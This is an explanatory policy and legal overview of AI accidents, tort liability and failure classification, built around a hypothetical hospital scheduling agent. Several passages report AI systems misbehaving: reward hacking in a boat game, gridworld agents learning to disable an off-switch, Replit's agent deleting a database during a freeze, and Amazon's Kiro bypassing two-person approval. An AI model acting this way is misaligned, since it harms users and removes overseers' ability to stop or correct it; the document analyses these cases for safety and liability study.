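# Policy research on AI accidents and legal responsibility for them

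## What an AI accident is and how the law assigns responsibility

An AI accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system. Risk analysts study how the system failed and how to prevent the same failure from happening again. Courts, and the legal scholars who write for them, have to decide who should have prevented the harm and who must pay for it.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, Abungu (2026) imagines a hospital that relies on an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision) to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a critical cardiac patient low priority, and the patient dies. Suppose a software company built the agent, the hospital bought it and put it to work, and a coordinator on the surgical ward relies on its schedule each morning. The company is the developer, the hospital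 is the deployer, and the coordinator is the user. None of them wanted the patient to die, so the death is an accident, even if some of them turn out to have been careless.

### Accidents, incidents and near misses

Some writers define "accident" in a way that requires good conduct. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, limits the word to unintentional failures by developers who mean well and follow reasonable safety practices. Under that definition, the hospital death would stop being an accident once someone proved that the developer had skipped its tests. This is a problem because a court still has to determine whether the developer took reasonable care. An older technical definition avoids it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues say an accident happens when a designer has a certain task in mind and the system produces harmful and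 unexpected results. They include designers who "are not careful about the learning process", so an accident in their sense can be somebody's fault.

The broad usage also covers behaviour that looks deliberate. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a model that is given the innocuous goal of making money and pursues it by hacking into bank accounts. This counts as an accident because no person intended the theft.

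An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, has proposed a longer definition for governments to share. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) includes any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An incident that causes a death is classed as "serious". The definition applies regardless of intent, so a count of incidents can include deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

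A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the coordinator had spotted the error at seven in the morning and moved the patient back to the top of the list, the agent's mistake would have been the same, but nobody would have had grounds to sue. An analyst would have learned almost as much from that near miss as from the death. Perset and Aranda therefore put near misses in a separate category of "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. It is hard to tell near misses from harmful incidents from the outside. One classification of entries in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports, lists 41 incidents that caused harm, 15 near misses and 44 for which the answer is unclear or unknown.

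Analysts also want to know the failure mode, the specific way the system went wrong. The hospital's agent might have met a type of patient record that rarely appeared in its training data. Or it might have pursued a badly specified goal, such as keeping every operating room full, at the expense of urgent cases. Policy researchers sort failures into classes because failures that lead to the same death can need different repairs.

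### Why a trained model can fail in ways nobody wrote

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a conventional scheduling program postponed an urgent operation, an engineer could in principle find the line of code that ranked the patient too low. The model at the core of a modern AI system contains no such line. As Ramakrishnan (2026) explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, it is a mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. Its developers derive it from data. Roughly, they choose a structure with a very large number of adjustable values, feed it examples, score its outputs, and let an algorithm change the values until the scores improve. The finished model's output for a particular patient's record depends on all of those values together, and nobody at the company decided what it would be.

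An AI system can score well even when its objective omits something important. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because nothing in its objective concerns vases. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but cannot list every object that someone might mind losing. A hospital agent scored on short average waiting times and full operating rooms could similarly fail to account for how urgently a single patient needs care.

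Testing finds many such gaps before release, but not all of them. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, point out that no test programme can anticipate every way a system might misinterpret its instructions, and that with wide enough use even very rare malfunctions will occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for governments, says in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly that how models acquire capabilities and behave "is often difficult to predict, even for developers". The report also describes AI agents as increasingly capable and reliable, though still prone to basic errors.

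Explaining a failure afterwards is also difficult. A deep neural network, the usual kind of model, passes data through many interconnected layers, and its developers often cannot say why it produced a given output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow. Abungu reports that they have succeeded with small networks and simple tasks and have made some progress on larger ones. One obstacle is that a single unit in a large model may encode several unrelated concepts. The hospital might therefore have a complete log of what the agent did and still not know why it did it. Abungu does not accept this as an excuse, because he thinks the opacity results from developers' decisions to favour accuracy and efficiency over interpretability.

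### The elements of negligence

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured party can sue, usually for money. In the United States, Britain, Canada and other common-law countries, judges have made most of tort law case by case, though legislatures can change it. Tort law applies to new technologies by default. Ramakrishnan argues that as long as regulation of the most advanced models stays weak, tort law will be the main means of governing the physical dangers they create.

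Negligence, the most general tort, is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. American courts usually divide it into five elements: duty, breach, cause in fact, proximate cause and damage. The plaintiff, here the patient's family, must prove all five. Other countries divide negligence differently, but the substance changes little. According to the University of British Columbia's wiki, the Supreme Court of Canada lists four elements, treating cause "in fact and in law" as two parts of a single element.

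A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards particular people. The hospital owes one to its patient. The developer can owe one too, even though it never met the patient, because a company owes a general duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated it. A judge decides whether a duty exists, and in most American states foreseeability weighs heavily in that decision.

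Breach is conduct that falls short of reasonable care. A jury normally decides whether it occurred. Jurors again consider foreseeability, meaning how likely an injury was from the defendant's point of view at the time, along with how severe it might be and what precautions were available. They might ask whether the developer tested the agent on cardiac emergencies, and whether the hospital gave the coordinator the time and authority to overrule the list. If a company ignored its industry's safety standards, courts treat that as strong evidence of negligence.

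The outcome alone does not settle whether there was a breach. Abungu retells an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers, though the damages will differ enormously. By the same reasoning, a hospital that used an untested agent and was lucky would have been as careless as one that did the same and whose patient died. A hospital that took every reasonable precaution would not be careless just because its patient died.

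The usual test for cause in fact, as stated in Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching handout *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, requires the plaintiff to show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the breach, that is, if the defendant had acted as a reasonable person would have. Foreseeability plays no part in this test. If the patient's heart would have failed before any surgeon could have operated, the claim fails, however sloppy the testing was. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observes that legal scholars writing on AI have largely avoided causation because it is so difficult to decide whether AI caused a given accident.

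Proximate cause limits which consequences of a careless act the defendant is legally responsible for. Under the handout's version of the foreseeability test, the harm must be of the same general type as a reasonable person would have foreseen. Death from delayed heart surgery easily meets this test, since delay is what makes bad scheduling dangerous. Suppose instead that a ceiling panel had fallen on the patient in the ward where she was waiting. She would have been elsewhere if the surgery had not been postponed, but falling ceilings are not among the risks that make an untested scheduling agent unsafe, so a court would probably reject the claim against the developer.

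Damage is the injury for which the plaintiff seeks money. The patient's death satisfies it, and a near miss does not.

Whether a court finds the harm foreseeable can depend on how the parties describe it. The family will say that a scheduling agent got its priorities wrong, which sounds foreseeable, while the developer will describe the exact and peculiar chain of events inside the model, which sounds like something nobody could have expected. Legal scholars disagree about which description courts should use.

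### Other kinds of liability, and regulation

Product liability holds makers and sellers liable for harm that a defective product causes. American law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, which The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes as a departure from the product's design, from a defect in the design itself. If every copy of the hospital's agent would have ranked the patient the same way, the family would have to show that the design was defective, which in many courts means comparing its risks and benefits with those of a reasonable alternative. The inquiry then begins to resemble negligence. A court must first decide whether software is a product at all. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that the most common answer was no, except where the software formed part of a physical object. By 2026, Abungu found courts and policymakers increasingly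 open to treating AI systems as products.

Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Someone who stores explosives in a populated area must pay for any damage the explosives cause, even after taking every precaution. If the same rule covered the hospital's agent, the family would still have to prove that the agent caused the death, but not that anyone had tested it badly. Judges rarely add to the list of activities they consider abnormally dangerous, so a developer faces strict liability mainly if courts or legislatures extend it.

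All of this is civil liability, in which one private party sues another, usually for money. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and can seek punishment, including prison. The same accident can lead to several proceedings. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, while the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal investigator, found that the company had lacked adequate processes for assessing safety. In *Addressing the Liability Gap in AI Accidents*, Vasudevan (2023) uses the case to warn against putting all the blame on the last person in the chain of events.

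Regulation can apply before anyone is harmed. A legislature or agency might require tests of every hospital scheduling agent, or a licence to sell one, and fine a company that broke the rule even if no patient suffered. A developer that obeyed the rule could still be liable to the family, because courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, unless a legislature has said otherwise.

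### What liability is for

Liability has two aims, compensation and deterrence. Damages compensate the patient's family, who would otherwise bear the whole loss. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers and hospitals a reason to take precautions, including ones that no regulator has thought of.

A rule that serves one aim can fail the other. A public insurance scheme could pay the victims of AI accidents without a lawsuit, but Vasudevan notes that it would weaken the motive of designers and manufacturers to invest in safety. Deterrence is also limited because no court can collect more than a company owns. Ramakrishnan, who on the whole defends negligence as the main basis for governing advanced models, warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems. If the company had studied how its agent ranked unusual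 cardiac patients, the study might have saved the patient, but it might also have given the family their strongest evidence in a lawsuit.

### Who studies AI accidents

Policy institutes produce much of the research on AI failures. Arnold and Toner wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's later report *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses the AI Incident Database to examine how AI use leads to harm in practice. Others explain the law to non-lawyers, as RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* does for developers and policymakers.

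Members of law faculties make most of the doctrinal arguments. Some also work on the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which is meant to guide courts and which the institute's council approved as a project in October 2024. AI safety researchers in companies, universities and specialised organisations study why models misbehave, and the Institute for Law and AI, with which Abungu is affiliated, connects such work to legal doctrine. Among public and intergovernmental bodies, the OECD works on common definitions and the UK's AI Security Institute tracks what the most advanced models can do. Law reform bodies have also begun to take positions. The committee behind the British Columbia Law Institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* rejected the view that strict liability is the only answer to harm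 from AI.

### One death, two inquiries

An analyst who investigates the hospital death starts from the outcome and works backwards. Suppose she finds that the patient's referral arrived in a format that was rare in the training data, and that the agent ranked every referral in that format low. She recommends a new test, and other hospitals adopt it. It does not matter to her that nobody had thought of the test before, because her job is to collect knowledge gained after the event, or ex post.

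The jury hears about the same referral format but must use it differently. American courts assess breach by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time (the ex ante view) and warn against hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. Arnold and Toner remark that even the Challenger disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown can seem predictable and preventable in retrospect. The hospital case is even harder in one respect, because the evidence that explains the death may not have existed until the analyst looked for it. Once she has found the faulty ranking, the missing test looks obvious, but the jury must decide whether a reasonable developer would have thought of it before the patient died.

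## How policy researchers classify AI failures

In 2021, Arnold and Toner offered policymakers an early scheme that sorts AI failures into three classes. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected input makes the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system during operation. The rare referral format behind the hospital death points to a robustness failure, while the goal of keeping every operating room full would point to a specification failure.

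### Robustness, specification and assurance

Robustness failures often come from a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, which engineers call distributional shift. In 2018 BBC News reported that a face in a bus advertisement had fooled a facial recognition system in China. Arnold and Toner base a hypothetical scenario on that event. A driverless taxi company trains its cars to brake for faces near the windscreen, and its engineers show that the feature works by stepping in front of moving cars. The company sends the update to its whole fleet while city buses are carrying pictures of a singer's face, and the cars begin stopping abruptly whenever a bus comes near. The engineers had shown that the cars braked for real people, but nobody had thought to test them near a poster. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Researchers have made vision systems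 ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on them, so robustness failures include attacks as well as accidents.

Specification failures arise when the designer's rule captures only part of what people want. During the California wildfires of December 2017, drivers told reporters that navigation apps such as Waze had sent them into the flames. In Arnold and Toner's fictional version, this happens without any malfunction. The routing algorithm favors roads with little traffic and doesn't account for fire, so it sends drivers down evacuated streets. In a related problem called reward hacking, a system meets its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. One program playing a video game learned to set its own boat on fire because that earned points.

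The same product can fail in both ways. Arnold and Toner imagine software that decides which power stations a utility should run. It causes one blackout after an engineer elsewhere accidentally feeds it simulated data. The utility adds a filter for implausible data, but the filter doesn't fix the software's objective, which omits wear on the equipment. To profit from high prices during a heat wave, the software runs the turbines until they break, causing a second blackout.

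Assurance failures involve the people who oversee a system. Companies often check only a small sample of a model's decisions by hand, so they learn about its average behaviour but little about extreme cases. Operators who repeatedly see a system succeed tend to stop checking it.

CSET's 2025 study *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* describes a case involving ETS, which ran an English test for people seeking British visas. ETS used voice recognition software to catch candidates who had sent someone else to take the test. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before a flagged result became invalid. Staff invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and called the rest questionable, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations based on their list. The reviewers judged one recording at a time, and nobody analysed the totals,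 from which anyone could have seen that something was wrong.

### Where the three classes come from

Arnold and Toner credit the three-part framework to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Amodei and colleagues had earlier proposed a technical scheme that sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong. The designer may write the wrong objective. The designer may also know the right objective but lack the resources to check it often, so that the system extrapolates badly from a few checks. Or the objective may be right, but the training data or the model is too poor to achieve it.

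Leike, Martic, Ortega and colleagues (2017) turned part of this into a formal test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They built small grid worlds in which an agent learns by collecting a reward, R. They also scored the agent on a second function, R*, which measured what they wanted it to do and which the agent never saw. They call a problem one of robustness if R and R* are identical, and one of specification if they differ.

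In one of these worlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point with every step. The direct route crosses a square that, half the time, traps the agent until the episode ends, while it keeps losing points. A button disables the trap. Pressing it takes a few extra steps but removes the risk of being trapped, so an agent that maximises R will press it. The researchers meant the trap to represent a person switching the agent off, and an agent scores higher on R* if it leaves the button alone. They tested two standard learning algorithms. With some tuning, both became quite good at collecting the visible reward, but they did poorly on R* in the specification worlds.

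The off-switch world also shows how loosely the classes fit. Leike and colleagues treat it as a specification problem, but Arnold and Toner classify a system that learns during training to resist control as an assurance problem. A companion overview from CSET defines assurance differently, as making a system easy for its operators to analyse and understand. Outside the laboratory, nobody writes R* down, and Leike and colleagues acknowledge that it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wishes for. To classify a real failure as one of specification, an investigator has to reconstruct those wishes, and once there is a lawsuit the designer has a reason to describe them favourably.

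### Accident, misuse and structure

All three classes describe ways a single system can fail. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which covers how AI changes the incentives of the people and states around it, and how existing incentives shape the AI that people build.

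Some policy researchers distinguish misuse, accidents and structural causes by asking what change would have made the harm much less likely. If better motives in one user or more caution in one engineer would have been enough, the misuse or accident view is adequate. If the danger would have been about the same whoever held the job, the cause is structural. They compare the structural case to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

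The main example is the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a robustness failure. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

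This case is less purely structural than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest. The engineers made an identifiable decision, and a reasonable person could have foreseen that a car without its emergency brake might hit somebody. The pressure on them explains the decision but does not make it careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example is more clearly structural. If AI helps one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state may feel pressed to strike first in a crisis, even when no AI system malfunctions or takes part in the fighting. It is hard to see whom the victims of such a war could sue.

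Arnold and Toner also write that competitive pressure makes accidents more likely. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not use machine learning. Boeing developed it in haste to match an Airbus plane. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, killing hundreds of people.

### Whether the word "accident" hides negligence

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Krueger (2023) objected to classifying AI risks as either accidents or misuse. He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), here the chance that AI causes human extinction, but his argument applies to smaller harms too. He expects companies to deploy AI negligently or recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he would expect with any technology that can seriously harm outsiders. Such conduct falls between the two categories. Calling the result an accident, he argues, makes it sound like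 something nobody could have predicted and absolves people who "should have known better", while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted the harm.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that when a product fails, "accident" does suggest that someone is to blame. The 737 MAX crashes are accidents, and people blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" sounded more as though no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He conceded that outside the deployment of products, "accident" does suggest that nobody is to blame. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that people who picture AI disasters as accidents may conclude that developers simply need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers towards less caution. Krueger later added that his main objection was to presenting accident and misuse as the only two options.

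Shah seems to be right about the meaning of the word. Steven Byrnes pointed out in the same discussion that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, had "accident" in its title and still assigned a great deal of blame. But Krueger also wrote that a known side effect is not an accident, and this point does not depend on vocabulary. A company that releases a system knowing that it will hurt some people does not intend the injuries, but its position is very different from that of a company that never thought of them. A scheme that sorts failures only by intention puts both companies in the same class.

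### Normal accidents

The meltdown at Three Mile Island also partly prompted the best-known theory of failures that have no single faulty part, which the sociologist Charles Perrow published in *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) explains the theory and applies it to AI. The theory rests on two properties of systems. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that its operators cannot anticipate or follow. It has tight coupling when trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving little chance to stop it. Perrow held that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that its operators cannot understand as it unfolds. He called such accidents "normal" because the system's design makes them possible, even if they are rare.

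Arnold and Toner describe a scenario in which a windstorm disrupts some of the sensors at a chemical plant. A model that uses the sensor data to determine whether the exhaust vents can safely stay open continues to output "safe". The operators, who have come to trust the model, leave the vents open. Managers elsewhere in the plant begin an unscheduled production run for an urgent order, producing chlorine gas that drifts towards the city. If any one of these events had gone differently, the gas might not have escaped. Arnold and Toner classify the case as a robustness failure, which accurately describes the model's part in it, but an investigator who started with the managers would have described a failure of communication.

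Perrow believed that large organisations cannot easily reduce both complexity and tight coupling. Letting local staff decide for themselves loosens the coupling but makes the whole more complex, while centralising control reduces the complexity but tightens the coupling. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he did not class the Bhopal gas leak, the Challenger explosion and Chernobyl as normal accidents, because he found that they involved serious managerial failures and were not inevitable. A developer therefore cannot establish that an accident was normal just by showing that the system was complicated.

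*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises an argument by Maas that even narrow AI applications are prone to such accidents, because the applications are complex and opaque and interact quickly, their designers have other objectives besides safety, and their makers race one another. Several of these conditions are choices. A hospital can decide how many other systems its scheduling agent may control and how fast it may act, and these decisions affect how exposed the hospital is, even to a chain of events that nobody could have predicted.

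High-reliability theorists answer Perrow by pointing to organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. Williams reports Karl Weick's finding that these organisations put safety first in their strategy, build in redundancy, pay close attention to procedures, train continuously (often in simulations), and leave decisions to the people closest to the problem. They avoid Perrow's dilemma by decentralising decisions while keeping goals and culture shared. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses of AI, the people and the AI system together must function as a high-reliability organisation.

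Shrivastava and colleagues, as summarised by Williams, argue that the two camps may be describing different periods in an organisation's life. An accident may be certain in the long run but so distant that the system is retired first. Meanwhile, a good safety record makes staff complacent, and they depart from written procedures to save time, a process known as practical drift. When a sudden emergency then requires close coordination, they can no longer manage it. Arnold and Toner imagine tanker captains who sometimes skip the human lookout because the computer vision system works so well, until it misses floating debris on a foggy night. Courts can deal with such drift more easily than with a true normal accident, because a manager could have noticed and corrected the skipped lookouts.

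Practitioners of systems safety, the engineering tradition that *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies to AI, look for hazards, meaning states of the system that come before a loss, and try to design them out. The engineers of the chemical plant could do this without foreseeing a windstorm. They only had to recognise that open vents during a chlorine run were dangerous and install a control that made the combination impossible. *Unsafe at any AUC* criticises much AI work for confusing safety with better performance and so pushing responsibility onto front-line developers or consumers.

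### Six mechanisms found in recorded incidents

Most of these classes began as arguments or scenarios, but CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, by Mia Hoffmann, started from the AI Incident Database. CSET researchers had already annotated more than 200 incidents and reconstructed the "chain of harm" in each, the events leading from the use of the AI system to the harm. They counted a case only if they could link the system's behaviour directly to the harm. Hoffmann drew six mechanisms from recurring patterns in those chains. She then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents, because the first sample was not random and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023.

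Three of the mechanisms are intentional. In harm by design, the developer builds a system to cause harm, such as an app for making fake nude images of real people. In misuse, a user uses a legitimate system to cause harm. The third is an attack on the AI system itself. The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight (as in the visa case) and integration harm.

Integration harm does not fit clearly into any of the three classes from 2021. It occurs when a system works as intended and nobody misuses it, but using it in a particular setting still causes damage. Chicago's police, for example, deployed ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts officers. Over the following six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number. As a result, officers reached emergency callers more slowly and were less likely to make an arrest. A more accurate detector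 would not necessarily have helped, because the problem was how the police spent their time.

AI failures were the most common mechanism, present in 89 of the 200 incidents. One of Hoffmann's examples is an algorithm that set home care hours for disabled people in Arkansas. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The agency may not have been able to predict the fault before deployment, but the complaints gave it a reason to look for it afterwards.

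The figures need careful reading because the database depends on news reports, which favour striking events, and because several mechanisms can contribute to one incident. In 48 cases Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. She also concludes that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, citing a series of injuries caused by single-purpose systems. These injuries show that a limited system can do serious damage, but they do not measure how damage varies with capability.

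Her treatment of intention matters most for the law. She assumes that a borderline harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. She also describes intention as a spectrum that includes developers and deployers who negligently failed to consider an effect or recklessly disregarded an easily foreseeable one. The careless companies that worry Krueger would therefore mostly be counted on the unintentional side, together with companies that took reasonable care.

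### Schemes for AI agents

AI agents add a difficulty because they act on their own mistakes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a hallucination (a false statement generated by a model) that leads to a wrong command to another program and then affects every later step. It sorts agent failures under five dimensions of trust and rates their severity by criteria that include whether anyone can reverse the harm or detect the problem in time. The ratings are illustrative and based on the authors' own judgement. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) instead sorts faults by type, symptom and root cause, which suits engineers looking for a bug.

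In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify what went wrong between AI agents and the people using or encountering them. They searched 3,754 records in two public incident archives, screened 950 candidates against their sources and kept 695, from which they developed 12 failure modes. In a boundary violation, for instance, the agent accesses or does more than its users understood they had delegated. In another mode, nobody could intervene in time. The researchers then checked 280 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate the search missed more than 200 incidents, so the collection is a poor guide to how common agent failures are. But none of the 23 required a new failure mode, which is some evidence that the list of modes is complete.

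All 12 failure modes occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone, but greater autonomy changed the form they took. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's working database during a freeze on changes, and he learned of it only afterwards. In the same year, Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the required two-person approval. Kiro took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours, affecting people who had never used the agent.

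Wang and colleagues conclude that people's ability to see, stop and undo an agent's actions depends on how the agent is configured as well as on the underlying model. Two hospitals could buy the same scheduling agent and face different dangers if one lets it postpone operations by itself and the other requires a surgeon's approval. Before any accident, each hospital could at least find out what its agent is allowed to do.

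### From failure class to legal question

Classifying a failure helps a court identify the responsible party, but often leaves more than one candidate. For a specification failure, the court would look to whoever chose the objective, who may not be the developer. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, factory managers tell an AI system to minimise unplanned outages on a packaging line, and it does so by destroying the machines that make the products. Responsibility could fall on the managers, who chose the goal, or on the developer, who sold a system that accepted it without limits.

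Responsibility for assurance failures is similarly divided. CSET reports that federal investigators of crashes involving driver-assistance systems found many in which the car returned control to the driver less than a second before impact. A driver who stopped watching the road looks careless, but a manufacturer that designs such a handover leaves the driver no time to react. Courts have separate rules for dividing fault between parties in this position.

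With normal accidents and structural risks, there may be no one to hold responsible, or so many possible parties that each can blame the others. Classifying a failure also doesn't establish whether anyone was careless. A robustness failure might occur because the developer skipped a test that any competent developer would have run, or because the system received an input that nobody had ever seen.

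The table connects the classes to the legal elements described earlier. Researchers did not devise the classes for courts, so the last column is an inference from the general rules of liability.

| Failure class | What could be known beforehand | Who was placed to know it | Legal question it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | That unfamiliar inputs would occur, though often not which ones | The developer, from its data and tests; the deployer, from local conditions | Was this kind of input foreseeable, and did reasonable care require a test for it? |
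| Specification | That the objective left out something people value | Whoever set the objective: developer, deployer or user | Was the choice of objective a breach, or the design defective compared with a reasonable alternative? |
| Assurance, including failures of human oversight | That people defer to reliable systems and react slowly; warning signs such as a 97% flag rate | The deployer that organised supervision; the developer that designed the controls | Who fell short of reasonable care, and does an operator's lapse relieve the others? |
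| Misuse and attacks | Methods that people have already used against similar systems | The developer and deployer; the wrongdoer knows the actual plan | Did the developer have a duty to guard against another person's wrongdoing? |
| Integration harm | Likely effects on the people and work around the system | Chiefly the deployer | Should the deployer have assessed those effects, and did the system cause the loss? |
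| Agent exceeding its delegation | Its permissions, the approvals it needed and the actions nobody could undo | The deployer that configured it; the developer that set the defaults | Was the careless act in the configuration, the model's design or both? |
| Normal accident | That the system was complex and tightly coupled, but not the path of the failure | The organisation running the whole system | Must the defendant have foreseen the exact chain of events, or only the general type of harm? |
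| Structural risk | Pressures that reward less caution across an industry or between states | Executives, regulators and governments, often no single party | Did anyone owe the victim a duty of care, or is regulation the only remedy? |

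## How AI failures are recorded, reported and investigated

At 11:31 a.m. on 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial, a self-driving bus in the Japanese city of Toyooka swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service, posted a notice and promised to announce the cause as soon as it knew. Within a week, the AI Incident Database had listed the collision as Incident 1825.

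The entry states where the bus was and what it hit. An engineer trying to prevent the next collision would also want the sensor data, the software version and the bus's planned path. A lawyer suing over a worse crash would want all of that, plus the results of any tests done before the bus trial. The bus's maker and operator probably hold this material, and others will see only what those two are willing or obliged to hand over.

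### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and most of its material comes from the press. It groups all reports of one event under a single incident number. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. By mid-November 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1828, which roughly indicates the size of the collection. The database added 108 numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July.

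Those figures do not measure a trend in harm. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, the archive's quarterly review, explains that some of the 148 concern much older events, including an allegedly wrongful arrest from 2021. About 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed AI-made videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. A country with as many fakes would barely appear without a similar search.

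Software finds and classifies the events in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on about 1,000 a day that mention AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events, then labels each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and fill in the type of harm, the severity and the people affected. The system collects articles for four days after an event, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry.

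This method covers far more events than volunteers could, but the entries are uneven. On 1 December 2026, the monitor used the label "hazard" for an AI-driven attack on two Greek ministries that defenders had stopped, which is a near miss in the ordinary sense. The next day it gave the same label to a report that Elon Musk had warned of human extinction, and recorded the type of harm as physical death. A count of hazards therefore includes public warnings as well as near misses. The monitor also used the label "incident" for a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of copying a company's product database, although no court had ruled on the accusation.

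Duplicates distort the numbers too. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

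### Why counts are not rates

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities. Put as a formula:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

If the number of reported AI incidents doubles, it could mean that the systems have become twice as dangerous, that people are using them twice as much, or that journalists are reporting twice as many of the same mishaps. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME, citing the AI Incident Database, that reports of AI incidents had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Most readers probably took this growth in reports as a measure of how much more dangerous the systems had become.

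The share of AI failures that gets recorded changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each mishap less newsworthy. It suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger effect. The share also varies between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' securities filings, warns that press-based records over-represent large, English-speaking AI firms.

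The press and the archive can even draw on each other. Abraham and colleagues describe an informal post on the archive's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" as finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

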